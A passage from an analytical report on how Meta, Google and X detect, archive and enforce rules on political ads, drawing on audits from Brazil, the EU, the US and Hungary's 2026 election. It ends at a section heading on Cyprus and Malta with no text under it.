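To find political ads from unknown advertisers, researchers have to collect ads of all kinds and sort them. Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues did this during Brazil's 2018 election for *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020). More than 2,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the Facebook ads they saw, and 715 used it actively. The extension could not read the tag on declared political ads, so it collected only undeclared ads. The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise political content.

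Of about 38,000 ads that ran in Portuguese during the campaign and were not declared as political, the researchers found that 835, or roughly 2%, were political. They could not estimate the share of political ads that Facebook missed, because they had no declared ads from the same volunteers for comparison. Some of the 835 ads may also have broken Brazilian law, which allowed only candidates, parties and coalitions to pay for election content on social networks.

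The EU's Digital Services Act made a much larger search possible by requiring Meta, since August 2023, to archive every ad aimed at people in the EU, political or not. Researchers no longer need volunteers or daily copying to collect the ads. AI Forensics labelled over 3,000 ads in 14 languages by hand and used them to train a language model to classify ads as political or not from their text. Paul Bouchaud ran the model on 30 million ads launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024.

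By this method, advertisers had left 66% of political ads undeclared, and Meta had acted on less than 5% of those. It did best in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, where it caught 22.8%. In Hungary it caught 3.9%. The researchers also checked 100 ads per country that Meta had flagged as political and found that 60% fell outside its guidelines.

Bouchaud and Liénard (2024), in *Beyond the Guidelines*, studied the same number of EU countries and found similar figures. They estimate that Meta moderated 7.7% of undeclared political ads, and that over 60% of the ads it moderated as political did not meet its definition. Bouchaud worked on both studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

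These results look far worse for Meta than the 2022 audit almost entirely because advertisers declared a smaller share of their political ads. They declared about 95% on the clearly political pages in that audit, but only 34% in the AI Forensics study. Meta detected undeclared ads at about the same rate, catching 4.9% of those from clearly political pages in 2020 and 2021, and between 4% and 8% of undeclared political ads in the EU in 2024.

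The main reason is that the researchers looked at different advertisers. Le Pochat and colleagues counted missed ads only from politicians, parties and similar pages, which have public identities and mostly follow the rules. Bouchaud's model covered ads from everyone, including charities that may not think of their work as political and fake accounts set up to deceive. Also, nearly half of the political ads in Le Pochat's audit came from the US, where advertisers declared their ads most often.

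Scams add to the number of undeclared political ads. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) describes more than 8,000 misleading ads, most of which promoted an investment fraud with false news stories about politicians such as Keir Starmer. Meta's definition of a political ad covers any ad about a political figure, so these ads can count as political even though the people behind them were after money rather than votes.

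The 66% figure may also depend on how AI Forensics read Meta's definition. Its researchers thought fewer than half of the *declared* ads in their sample met the guidelines, whereas Le Pochat and colleagues accepted 275 of 300 in the US. If the 66% figure rests on the same strict reading, it excludes many declared ads from the comparison. Counting all declared ads as political would bring the undeclared share below half.

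A classifier's mistakes also matter more when political ads are rare. In CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024), Bouchaud estimated that about 2% of the 30 million ads, or 600,000, were political. If the model wrongly labelled just 1% of the other ads as political, it would add 294,000 false cases, nearly half of that total. AI Forensics reports an F1 score of 0.88, a measure that combines precision and recall, but it tested the model on a collection deliberately stocked with political examples, so I expect more false alarms among millions of mostly commercial ads.

 

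The same problem limits what Meta could do with such a model. Bouchaud told CNRS News that building it took one person a month, and concluded that a company of Meta's size must lack the will to detect hidden campaigns. But mislabeling an ordinary ad only makes a researcher's statistics less accurate, whereas it would lead Meta to take down a legitimate ad. At an error rate of 1%, Meta would have blocked about 294,000 legitimate ads in two months.

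Bouchaud's case is stronger for ads that are obviously political. AI Forensics found 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron, and Meta had moderated only 16.3% of them. A search for the president's name would have found the rest for a human to review.

AI Forensics also traced 3,826 ads in France and Germany to Doppelgänger, a pro-Russian operation that imitates the websites of real newspapers. Meta had moderated less than 20% of these ads. By the group's count, the ads reached 38 million accounts, though an account that saw several ads was counted once for each. *Meta Pro-Russian Ads Campaigns* (2024), the group's follow-up on the weeks before the European elections, found that Meta was still approving such ads without political disclaimers and that the operation had spread to Italy and Poland.

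Meta had described the operation as having a low impact on its platform, and CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) gives that some support. CheckFirst used leaked files from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind the campaign, to estimate that the agency's ads in the EU drew about 123,000 clicks after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023. That is around 15 clicks for each of the more than 8,000 ads. The low number of clicks may mean that the propaganda persuaded few people, but it doesn't excuse Meta for failing to recognise the ads. CheckFirst estimates that Meta earned at least $338,000 from them.

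Meta has banned political ads in the EU since October 2025, so newer European figures measure how well it enforces the ban rather than its earlier declaration rules. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* reports that Meta removed 19 of 181 ads as political, but a ban gives advertisers a reason to disguise ads they would once have declared.

### Disagreement over what is political

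Some of the errors in these audits depend on who is judging. Sosnovik and Goga (2021), in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, examined 54,600 Facebook ads that volunteers had collected for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, between June 2018 and May 2020. At least three volunteers had voted on whether each ad was political, without being given a definition. The volunteers disagreed on more than half of the ads.

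Advertisers did not declare 4% of the ads that every volunteer considered political, 7% of those that only a majority did, and 26% of those that only a minority did. These are not estimates for Facebook as a whole, because ProPublica shared only ads that carried a disclaimer or had at least one vote for "political". The volunteers could also see the disclaimers, which may have influenced their votes.

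The disputed ads were mostly about social issues. The World Food Programme ran an undeclared ad asking people to sign a petition for food deliveries to Yemen, and two thirds of the volunteers who voted on it called it political. The environmental magazine Grist declared an ad about the future of arugula as political, though none of the volunteers thought it was. An advertiser might declare an ad like that out of caution, or because Facebook had insisted on it.

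Experts also have trouble deciding which ads are political. Le Pochat and his colleagues knew Facebook's policy well and discussed their disagreements, but they still could not classify 23% of the flagged ads in their sample. They often could not tell whether an ad about a social issue was trying to influence public opinion, which the policy requires for it to count as political. One hard case was a property listing with a candidate's sign visible in the yard.

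Vague rules do not explain most of the clearest failures. Sosnovik and Goga paid people to sort a sample of the undeclared ads that every volunteer had called political. About 72% of the sample concerned a politician, a party or an election, which all the major platforms treat as political. Le Pochat and his colleagues likewise counted missed ads only on pages whose owners had to declare every ad. Meta can fairly argue that no detection system would satisfy every auditor, but it chose the broad definition itself and could have made it easier to apply.

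Identical ads are an even simpler test, since a platform that has already removed an ad only needs to find the copies. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues searched the political-ad archives of Facebook and Google, including YouTube, and found 11,549 ads that the companies had left up after removing at least one identical ad. The companies may have removed ads for breaking any advertising rule, so this count does not measure how well they detect undeclared ads. It does show inconsistent enforcement that a vague definition of politics cannot explain. On Google, the copies that stayed up had about 1.1 billion views, compared with 700 million for the ones it removed.

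AI Forensics saw the same pattern in Europe, where Meta correctly flagged some ads but left duplicates running. In the US, *Exploiting Meta's Weaknesses, Deceptive Political Ads Thrived on Facebook and Instagram*, an investigation published shortly before the 2024 election, found that Meta had removed some deceptive ads but missed thousands of others with similar or identical content. Because the investigation focused on deception, it does not measure what share of undeclared ads Meta caught, but it suggests that Meta was still missing copies after the 2022 audit.

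### What a test of Google found

In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) tested Facebook and Google by buying ads. Before the 2018 midterm elections, seven volunteers tried to publish 477 non-political ads that might look political. Some advertised albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate. Others promoted Veterans Day parades or urged people to visit a national park before climate change destroyed it.

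Facebook blocked 10 of 238 ads (4.2%), and Google blocked none of 239. Nine of the ten ads that Facebook wrongly blocked involved parks or parades. The researchers appealed two of the decisions, and Facebook reversed both. Facebook changed its policy on government advertising the following year, but the researchers could not tell whether their work had contributed.

The 4.2% is consistent with the 55% in the later audit. Matias and colleagues measured the share of ordinary ads that Facebook blocked, while Le Pochat and colleagues measured the share of flagged ads that were ordinary. Ordinary ads vastly outnumber undeclared political ones, so even if a platform flags only a small share of ordinary ads, they can make up most of the ads it flags.

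Google blocked none of the 239 ads, but this result is harder to interpret. Its rules covered ads featuring federal candidates and not social issues, so it was unlikely to confuse an ad for a park or a parade with a political ad. A system that checked nothing would have produced the same result. To find out whether Google was checking, the researchers would have had to buy undeclared campaign ads and see whether it stopped them. They decided against this because US law bars tax-exempt universities from electioneering and because the ads might have influenced real voters.

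## Do the ad libraries let outsiders check?

Meta's library has let outsiders find many of the company's mistakes. Google's is harder to search, and in 2025 Google closed its archive of EU political ads. X publishes a file of US political ads that at first left out about 98% of the revenue. Outsiders cannot reliably confirm that the current version is complete.

### How to test a library

In the most direct test of an ad library, researchers record ads as people see them, wait until the company should have archived them, and then look up each one. The share they find measures how complete the library is. They can also check whether the entries they find name the buyer, give the dates and describe the audience.

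A researcher may fail to find an ad in a library for several reasons. The company may have lost it or archived it late, or the search tool may be too crude to find it. If the library holds only political ads, the company may also have failed to detect that the ad was political. The DSA rules out this last reason in the EU by requiring the largest platforms to archive every ad. In the US, researchers using a political archive still have to work out which reason applies.

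Another method is to check the company's records against each other. Researchers download the archive repeatedly and look for ads that have disappeared between copies, or they compare the company's published totals with the ads they can retrieve. This can expose ads that the company has lost or withdrawn, but not ads that it never archived. Neither method can establish whether the buyer named in the library really paid for the ad.

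### One hundred ads from each platform

*Full Disclosure* (2024) reports a test by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company. Between December 2023 and January 2024 the researchers captured 100 ads on each platform. Twenty-four hours later they searched for the same ads in that platform's ad library, by keyword or advertiser.

| Service | Ads found | Other problems |
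|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 13% of ads did not name the beneficiary |
| Instagram | 83% | Shares Facebook's library |
| YouTube | 100% | No keyword search |
| Google Search | 67% | No keyword search; some ads appear late or in several versions |
| X | 100% | Slow download, with links instead of the ads themselves |

The 67% for Google Search may be too low. Some ads take 48 to 72 hours to appear in the library. Advertisers can also supply several headlines and images for Google to combine, so the version a researcher saw may not match the one in the library. A second search three days later would have separated the late ads from the missing ones. Mozilla offers no such explanation for Facebook, so Facebook's 35 missing ads are the more serious result.

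The samples are small. If the 100 Facebook ads were representative, the true share in the library was probably between 55% and 74%. Even if all 100 sampled ads are in a library, about 3% of the platform's ads could still be missing. The researchers also captured ads of every kind and did not test whether the libraries identified political ads correctly. Their results therefore describe the general archives kept under the DSA and can't be used to estimate what share of US political ads is missing from the voluntary archives.

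A complete library can still be hard to use. X's library had all 100 ads, yet Mozilla titled its announcement of the results *X’s transparency tools ‘an utter disappointment’* (2024). To see an advertiser's ads on X, a researcher had to request a spreadsheet, wait five to ten minutes for it to load and then follow a link to each ad. Google's website allowed searches only by advertiser or web domain, so anyone looking for groups that ran ads about voter fraud had to guess the groups' names first. Meta's library allowed keyword searches, but its tool for automated searches required a Facebook account and, for political ads, proof of identity.

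Mozilla credited Google and Meta with keeping their promises on older ads. Both libraries went back six years, although the DSA required only one, and Mozilla hoped the companies would keep the older material.

### Ads that disappeared from Facebook's archive

*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) checked a voluntary archive in more detail by comparing Facebook's records with each other. The researchers had downloaded about 3.7 million US political ads from May 2018 to June 2019. Facebook's summary report, which listed the pages that had bought such ads and how many each had run, included 16,160 ads that the researchers could not retrieve. They also had copies of 7,817 ads that had since disappeared from the library.

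The gaps were larger before the researchers contacted Facebook, which then restored 46,210 ads, worth at least $7.4 million, that it had accidentally left out. One bug had hidden the ads of certain deleted pages.

Facebook had withdrawn other ads on purpose. It exempted news publishers from the archive and applied the exemption to ads that were already there. It also excused advertisers who had not declared their ads in the system's first weeks. The researchers suspected that a third group, of 3,442 ads, had been removed because advertisers disputed the political label. One researcher read 300 of the withdrawn ads and judged that 79% had not met Facebook's criteria, so many of the removals may have been corrections. But the sample also contained ads from candidates for office, which always belong in the archive. The 79% figure applies only to withdrawn ads, not to everything Facebook had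 flagged.

Edelson and her co-authors considered the withdrawals a breach of Facebook's promise to keep political ads for seven years. Only about 0.2% of the ads were withdrawn, but nobody without an earlier copy could have noticed. In late 2019, shortly before a British general election, a fault made 40% of the library's ads inaccessible. Facebook did not report that publicly either, and researchers had to discover it themselves.

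The library's design also limited what the researchers could check. They could see undeclared ads that Facebook had caught, but not how many it had missed. Facebook reported exact spending for each combination of page and disclaimer only when it exceeded $100, so a buyer could obscure the size of a campaign by spreading it over many pages. When a page disappeared, outsiders couldn't tell whether Facebook had removed it or the owner had deleted it. The researchers saw several pages disappear and others with identical names and similar content appear later, but they couldn't tell whether Facebook had tried to stop these advertisers.

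Edelson and colleagues wanted an independent body to collect and keep the platforms' data. They would share their own copy only with groups Facebook had already approved to use its search tool.

### Facebook suspends the NYU researchers

Edelson and McCoy also ran a project at New York University (NYU) that did not need Facebook's data tools. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. This gave the researchers targeting information that the library lacked, and ads they could look up to see what the library had missed.

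In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers shut the extension down and delete the data. They kept it running. The following January, Facebook offered academics another way to study targeting. *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021) invited them to apply for access to the locations, interests and other criteria that political advertisers had selected. The data was useful, but Facebook decided who could have it. Researchers also couldn't use data on known political ads to find the ones that Facebook had failed to recognise as political.

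On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the personal accounts of Edelson, McCoy and others involved in the project, as well as their apps, pages and access to its research tools. They could no longer use the Ad Library's automated search. Facebook said the extension violated the company's terms by collecting data automatically, and that it gathered information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. Facebook also cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

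Facebook had reason to be careful about outside researchers. A few years earlier, an academic's app had passed data on tens of millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and that scandal led to the FTC order. But the NYU team replied that the people in question were advertisers, whose names appear publicly on their ads. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it to Firefox users, and said that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Two days after the suspensions, an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undercut Facebook's legal justification and left the company relying on its own terms, which it could have waived.

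Facebook also restricted use of the library's website. People could browse it, but Edelson and colleagues noted in 2020 that Facebook did not allow programs to read it. Le Pochat and colleagues used a program anyway for their audit, so the best estimate of how many ads Facebook missed depended on access that Facebook did not allow.

### Meta and Google in the 2024 European elections

Meyer (2025) compared Meta's and Google's ad libraries in *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google*, a study for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded research network. Teams in 15 countries looked for ads from the parties that won seats in the European Parliament, covering 1 April to 5 June 2024. They chose up to three ads per party on each platform and checked the library entries against 19 requirements in the TTPA, which did not yet apply. Meta fully met nine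 and Google seven.

The scores are a little better than they look. The teams could not assess three of the requirements, partly because the libraries did not link to the original ads, so the totals are really out of 16. Meta also partly met four more requirements, and Google five more. Both companies gave the sponsor's name, the dates, the amount spent and the targeting by age, gender and location. Neither disclosed whether it had suspended an earlier version of the ad, or how it used AI to choose who saw the ad. Google also did not name the payer when someone other than the sponsor paid.

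The companies broke no promise by falling short of rules that had not yet taken effect. But both had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, which committed them to keep complete, usable archives and allow customised searches. Google offered no keyword search, which fits poorly with that commitment, and the teams had to pick out relevant Google ads by hand. Meta's automated tool returned fewer ads than its website. Edelson and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between records five years earlier.

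Even so, Meyer could use the libraries to study campaign spending in detail. Nearly 30,000 ads ran in the 15 countries studied, at a total cost of €8.7 million. Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, spent about €851,000, almost a tenth of the total.

Part of the study can no longer be repeated. The teams recorded most of the targeting data in April and May 2025. Meta then stopped showing it, and by August it was missing for every country they checked. For Ireland, the teams had to use figures on who had seen the ads instead, which made it look as if Irish parties had targeted men and women separately when they had probably aimed at everyone.

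### What Google removed in Europe

Google stopped taking political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025 and closed its archive of earlier ones. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, describes the closure as the deletion of seven years of European political ad history. Google may still have the records, but the public can't use them. Mozilla was right to worry about material that the law did not require the companies to keep.

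*Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief Liberties prepared for the European Commission, reports that Google reclassified 60 to 70% of the ads it had previously labelled political. So even if an old ad is still in Google's general library, it may no longer have the label that would help a researcher find it.

The two companies also treat new violations differently. When Meta removes an ad for breaking its EU ban, the ad stays in the library behind a warning that visitors can click past. Google deletes it from the public library altogether. Someone who searches Google's library after an election will therefore find no record of violations, whatever happened during the campaign:

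| What happened | What Google's library shows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody bought political ads | No violations |
| Advertisers bought 100, and Google caught them all | No violations |
| Advertisers bought 100, and Google caught 60 | No violations, with 40 political ads among the ordinary ones |
| Advertisers bought 100, and Google caught none | No violations, with 100 political ads among the ordinary ones |

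On Meta, the researcher could count the 60 removed ads and search for the other 40 by keyword. On Google, the researcher would have to know in advance which advertisers to suspect, and save their ads while they were running. This is why Arning couldn't say whether political ads had run on YouTube during the Hungarian election.

Because Meta keeps its removed ads, researchers in Hungary could track 456 ads from pages affiliated with Fidesz in early 2026. Meta had classified 31% of them as political by 13 February and 71% by 16 February, which suggests that it classified ads slowly and inconsistently. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for Google. Meta's library has also deteriorated. Meta merged its EU political archive into the general one, and the ads it fails to recognise as political have no spending information.

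### X's file of US political ads

When Twitter launched its ad library in 2018, people could search for an account and see every ad the account had run in the past seven days. For US political advertisers, they could also see billing information, the demographic groups targeted, and the spending and views for each tweet. If Twitter took down an ad after a complaint, it left a marker in the library, but ads from suspended accounts disappeared.

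When X readmitted political advertisers in 2023, it replaced this with a downloadable file, which was badly incomplete. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) reports that media investigations have found political ads missing from platforms' libraries, and that one in 2023 led X to publish new data. The revised figure for X's political ad revenue was 50 times the old one, so the earlier disclosure had covered only about 2% of the money. The omission may have been a mistake, but X corrected it only after outsiders reported it.

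Four days before the 2024 presidential election, Carson and Wagner reported for Bloomberg that X had not updated the file since 25 October, although it usually did so every two business days. It had also missed an update the month before. Musk, who owns X, was campaigning for Donald Trump, and his political group, America PAC, had spent more than $233,000 on X ads by the last disclosure. Since early October it had aimed them only at Pennsylvania, a state Musk thought Trump had to win. Voters could not see what the group was buying on X in the last week of October. No law required X to publish the file. X did eventually catch up, since the Brennan Center's $24 million total for X covers January 2023 to 9 November 2024.

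An up-to-date file would still have left out some ads about the election, because X exempts news publishers from its political-ad disclosures. Meta also exempts them from its authorisation rules. In *Social media platforms fall short on enforcing ads policies*, Read and Mahoney (2024) looked for false claims about election integrity in ads from April to September 2024. They work for ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. They found that the Washington Times ran ads on X with unfounded claims that government offices were encouraging noncitizens to register to vote. The ads had at least 66 million views, but X did not disclose their cost or whom they targeted.

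The figures X does publish can be puzzling. One campaign by the Republican Party's Senate committee cost $600 and had more than 20 million views, or about 3 cents per thousand views. Political ads on X in the months before the election cost an average of about $1.39 per thousand, judging by numbers in The Hill's *Musk’s political posts viewed twice as many times as political ads*. X may have counted views the committee didn't pay for, or one of the figures may be wrong, but an outsider can't tell which.

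In January 2026 X still offered the US file and promised to update it every two business days. Anyone can check when X last updated it, but only X knows whether it contains every political ad. To find out, researchers would have to record political ads shown on X in the US and look them up, as Mozilla did with ads of all kinds in Europe.

X has a separate European library that covers all ads. The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly because of the library's defects. Researchers download a file for one advertiser at a time. According to X's *Ads transparency* page, a blank file "may indicate" that the advertiser ran no ads in that period, so here too an empty result doesn't establish whether the advertiser ran ads.

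### The most open company attracts the most criticism

Researchers learned much of what they know about Meta's failures from Meta's own ad library. Edelson and colleagues thanked Facebook's staff for publishing so much data and said their study would have been impossible without it. In NYU Tandon's announcement of the study, *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*, the team described Facebook's library as the only one with enough data to study meaningfully. Google's library left out issue ads, and Twitter's listed a few hundred advertisers, compared with 126,000 pages on Facebook.

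The library exposed deceptive advertisers as well as Facebook's mistakes. Edelson and colleagues looked for near-identical ads from pages that disclosed no connection to each other, and found 16 networks that seemed to be posing as communities. One had 23 pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots". The pages used mostly apolitical posts to attract people, and later ran the same political ads, each under its own name. The network spent $163,539, in amounts averaging $23. Facebook did not publish enough information to prove that the communities were fake, but without the library nobody outside the company could have connected the pages.

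The same imbalance existed in 2024. Read and Mahoney could search Meta's ads by keyword, and found that five advertisers had spent over $600,000 on ads that mentioned election integrity. On Google they could look up only groups already known for false claims, so they found examples but could not estimate the total. The Brennan Center analysed the content of more than $250 million worth of ads on Meta but none on the other platforms, because it had trouble getting the data. Meta appears in more critical studies partly because it is easier to study, and the shortage of audits of X is not evidence that X enforces its rules better.

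Meta deserves credit for only some of this evidence, since Le Pochat and colleagues copied ads in a way Facebook did not allow, and AI Forensics relied on an archive that the DSA requires. But Meta keeps its US archive of political ads voluntarily, and that archive has made the company's errors much easier to find.

Disclosure has embarrassed X too. A Washington Post analysis in the Press Herald used X's data to show that Democrats had spent over $1 million on political ads there in 2023. The buyers included members of Congress who had accused X of profiting from "terrorist propaganda". A year later the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used figures on paid ads to estimate that, at the rate advertisers paid, a campaign would have had to pay about $24 million for the reach of Musk's own political posts. Those posts had received 17.1 billion views since he endorsed Trump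 in July, while political ads costing $10.7 million had received 7.7 billion over the same period.

A company that publishes less avoids such comparisons and may also please its advertisers. Edelson and colleagues pointed out that many advertisers regard their targeting strategies as trade secrets. The researchers thought Facebook was unlikely to adopt all their recommendations without strong regulation.

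## Did bans on political ads hold?

Bans seem to have removed most of the political advertising they covered, because most advertisers obeyed them. But when Facebook paused political ads in 2020, and again when Meta banned them in the EU in October 2025, some advertisers kept buying them without declaring them as political. Meta often removed these ads late or not at all, and rarely stopped the buyers from coming back. Google may have kept more political advertisers out, but its ad library makes that hard to confirm. How well Twitter enforced its ban is unknown.

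### Facebook's pause in 2020

Facebook stopped accepting new political ads a week before the US election on 3 November 2020, partly to recheck the existing ones. After the vote, it stopped running political ads in the US altogether. Le Pochat and colleagues were already copying ads every day for their audit, so they could see how advertisers responded.

Researchers found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. These advertisers knew the rules, since they had followed them until the ban. The researchers judged the ads "very likely political" based on what the same pages had run before, without reading every ad. Some may have been harmless, such as a campaign group's job advertisement. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out every page that had already run an undeclared ad before the election.

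Five of the pages that Facebook had flagged most often had declared nearly all their ads as political until the election, then stopped declaring them but kept advertising. Some sold merchandise such as T-shirts with political messages, and others campaigned for civil rights or environmental policy. Facebook caught 3% of the ads they ran after the election. It also missed undeclared ads from a US senator who had run for president and spent almost $10 million on advertising.

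Facebook could easily have searched its own records for pages that had declared all their ads as political for months and then declared none during a ban. Staff could then have read those pages' new ads.

Most advertisers seem to have stopped. The study recorded about 1.9 million US political ads over seven months, and US advertisers dominated the data only until the election. Even if all 71,426 undeclared ads were political, they would equal less than 4% of the 1.9 million.

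### The freezes since 2020

Meta has kept the shorter, pre-election freeze on new political ads, which lets ads already running continue. In 2026 it began on 27 October and ended with the midterms on 3 November.

Meta can easily enforce the freeze on advertisers who declare their ads, because it can refuse anything new in the political category. Outsiders can check this, since the Ad Library shows when each declared ad started. Undeclared ads are as much of a problem as in 2020, and there seems to be no published count of them during the freezes of 2022, 2024 or 2026.

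The 2020 results suggest that some advertisers get around the freeze, but they may have less reason to than during the full pause. A campaign that knows the freeze date can launch its ads a few days early and keep them running, which the full pause did not allow.

### Twitter's ban

*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou, 2024) is the main audit of Twitter's advertising during its ban on political ads, but it tested the company's ban on adult ads instead. The researchers collected a random 1% of all tweets from July to December 2022 and identified 34,606 ads using a data field that named the software behind each tweet. They checked whether each ad was still there two weeks after collecting it.

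About 13,000 of the ads were sexual, and roughly 63% of those had disappeared, though advertisers may have deleted some themselves. Twitter did much worse in some languages. Fewer than 3% of the Japanese adult ads in the sample had disappeared.

These figures can't be applied to political ads, which are usually harder to recognise. But many of the adult ads that Twitter missed were just a full stop followed by a string of sexual words, and a company that overlooked those may well have overlooked political ads too. The ban's existence is therefore poor evidence that Twitter enforced it.

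Vekaria and colleagues thought researchers could use their method to test other rules, including the ban on political ads. Then Twitter withdrew the data field and ended free academic access. Researchers couldn't use Twitter's public archive of political ads to check the ban either, because the archive stopped on the day the ban began.

### Hungary after the EU bans

Google stopped taking political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October, both to avoid the TTPA's new duties. The law did not require either company to ban political ads, so each had to decide which ads its voluntary ban covered.

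Hungary was a difficult early test, with a parliamentary election due on 12 April 2026 and an unusual dependence on online ads. *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025), by the Hungarian fact-checking organisation Lakmusz, reports that political advertisers there spent about €5.5 million on Meta in the 90 days to 30 September, more per head than in any other EU country. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), from the Budapest research institute Political Capital, attributes 87% of the €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025 to government bodies, the governing party Fidesz and their allies.

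By December most of these ads had gone. Hunyadi and colleagues found that most of the major advertisers had no active ads or ran ads that were far less political. The size of the fall is uncertain because Google has published no spending data that researchers can analyse since 22 September, and Meta has published none since 27 September, according to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*.

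Fidesz's response suggests that it valued the ads it had lost. It built a group of nearly 50,000 online activists called "Fight Club", partly to make up for the lost ads, but Hunyadi and colleagues judged that this had only partly worked. In March 2026, Komuves reported for Reuters that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had asked supporters to spend at least ten minutes a day sharing posts and comments as part of a "40-day digital challenge".

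Some candidates kept advertising despite Meta's ban. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) cites Political Capital's figures showing that 14 Fidesz candidates placed 181 ads from 1 to 25 January. Meta classified 19 of them as political and took them down. It should have caught the other 162 too, whatever they were about, because the buyers were candidates.

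Political Capital found no ads from 92 of Fidesz's 106 constituency candidates. Four candidates placed 122 of the 181 ads, so Meta could have prevented about two thirds of them by restricting four pages.

Opposition parties also broke the ban. EDMO reports that Political Capital followed 407 politicians and groups in the first six weeks of 2026 and found 457 political ads from Fidesz and two opposition parties.

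### An advertiser that kept coming back

The National Resistance Movement (NEM in Hungarian), a campaign group with close ties to the government, ran AI-generated videos as ads on Facebook throughout the ban. One showed Péter Magyar, the leader of the main opposition party, Tisza, in a straitjacket. Another looked like a children's cartoon, in which a fox warned animals beside the river Tisza about a property tax.

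Hunyadi and colleagues, EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* and *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* give counts of NEM's ads at three dates:

| Date | Ads launched since the ban | Share Meta had classified as political | Minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | 76 | 62% | €64,300 |
| 15 February 2026 | 94 | 95% | €148,360 |
| 26 March 2026 | 183 | 84% | about €200,000 |

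NEM probably spent more than this, since the figures leave out ads that Meta had not classified as political.

The 84% figure is much higher than the 22% recall in the Facebook audit, but it includes ads that Meta classified after many people had seen them. Of the 47 ads that Meta had removed by early December, ten had run for less than an hour and eighteen for at least a week. NEM promoted one video with 30 ads that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classified only 21 of them as political.

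The delays helped NEM. Its most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people, while one it did not advertise had 28,000. NEM could also replace the ads it lost, because Meta let it submit more. According to *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*, NEM resubmitted removed ads with small changes, and there was no sign that Meta restricted the group itself.

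Automated systems may struggle to recognize the fox cartoon as political, since its meaning depends on knowing that Tisza is both a river and a party. Meta has less excuse for missing copies of a video it has already classified as political.

### Dog Adventures

Other advertisers hid who they were. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues) examines four anonymous Facebook pages that aimed AI-generated videos at a single constituency with about 76,000 voters. One of them, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), appeared on 19 February 2026 and began running ads the next day. It attacked the local Tisza candidate and praised the small Two-Tailed Dog Party, which denied any connection. The researchers suspect an attempt to split the opposition vote, but the Tisza candidate still won.

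The page ran 121 ads for five videos. Meta classified all the ads as political and repeatedly stopped individual ones, yet at least one was running every day from 20 February to 10 April. The three most widely seen ads each reached more than 110,000 accounts. Some of those accounts must have been outside the constituency, because Meta only estimates where people live.

In 111 of 116 cases (96%), the page launched another ad for the same video on the day an earlier ad ended or the day after. This is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, because the 116 cases include both ads that Meta removed and ads whose booking ran out, and the library often doesn't show which happened.

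The page also launched ads so often that a quick replacement was almost inevitable, whatever had ended the previous ad. It started ads for one video on eight of eleven days and never skipped two days in a row. The unbroken run of 50 days is better evidence that Meta's removals did not stop the campaign.

Meta got better at removing ads from another of the four pages, "Not Our War". It removed one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of 233 in February and 65 of 76 in March. But on 28 February, Meta finished removing ten ads for one of the page's videos, and the same video appeared that day in an ad from a page created the day before. That ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts. Meta had already decided that the video was political, so it only needed to recognise the video to catch the new ad.

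### What happened when researchers reported ads

Political Capital also reported violations directly to the companies during the Hungarian campaign. Meta usually answered in less than a day, and within one or two hours on election day. It removed 73% of the 1,739 items the institute reported, and 61% of the ads among them.

Google removed none of the 15 ads that Political Capital reported by email, and did not reply. The ads promoted the government's "National Petition" campaign, and Voltsichina and colleagues say Meta had removed almost identical ones. The test was small, and because all 15 ads came from one campaign, Google may have made a single decision that a government petition isn't political advertising.

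In October 2025, Hunyadi and colleagues found Google approving government ads. Google classified one from the Prime Minister's Cabinet Office as non-political, though it read "The West's puppets want to raise taxes". Meta approved a version too, but the government had left out the face of Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, which appeared on its street posters. The researchers think the government did this to get past Meta's filters.

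### Cyprus and Malta

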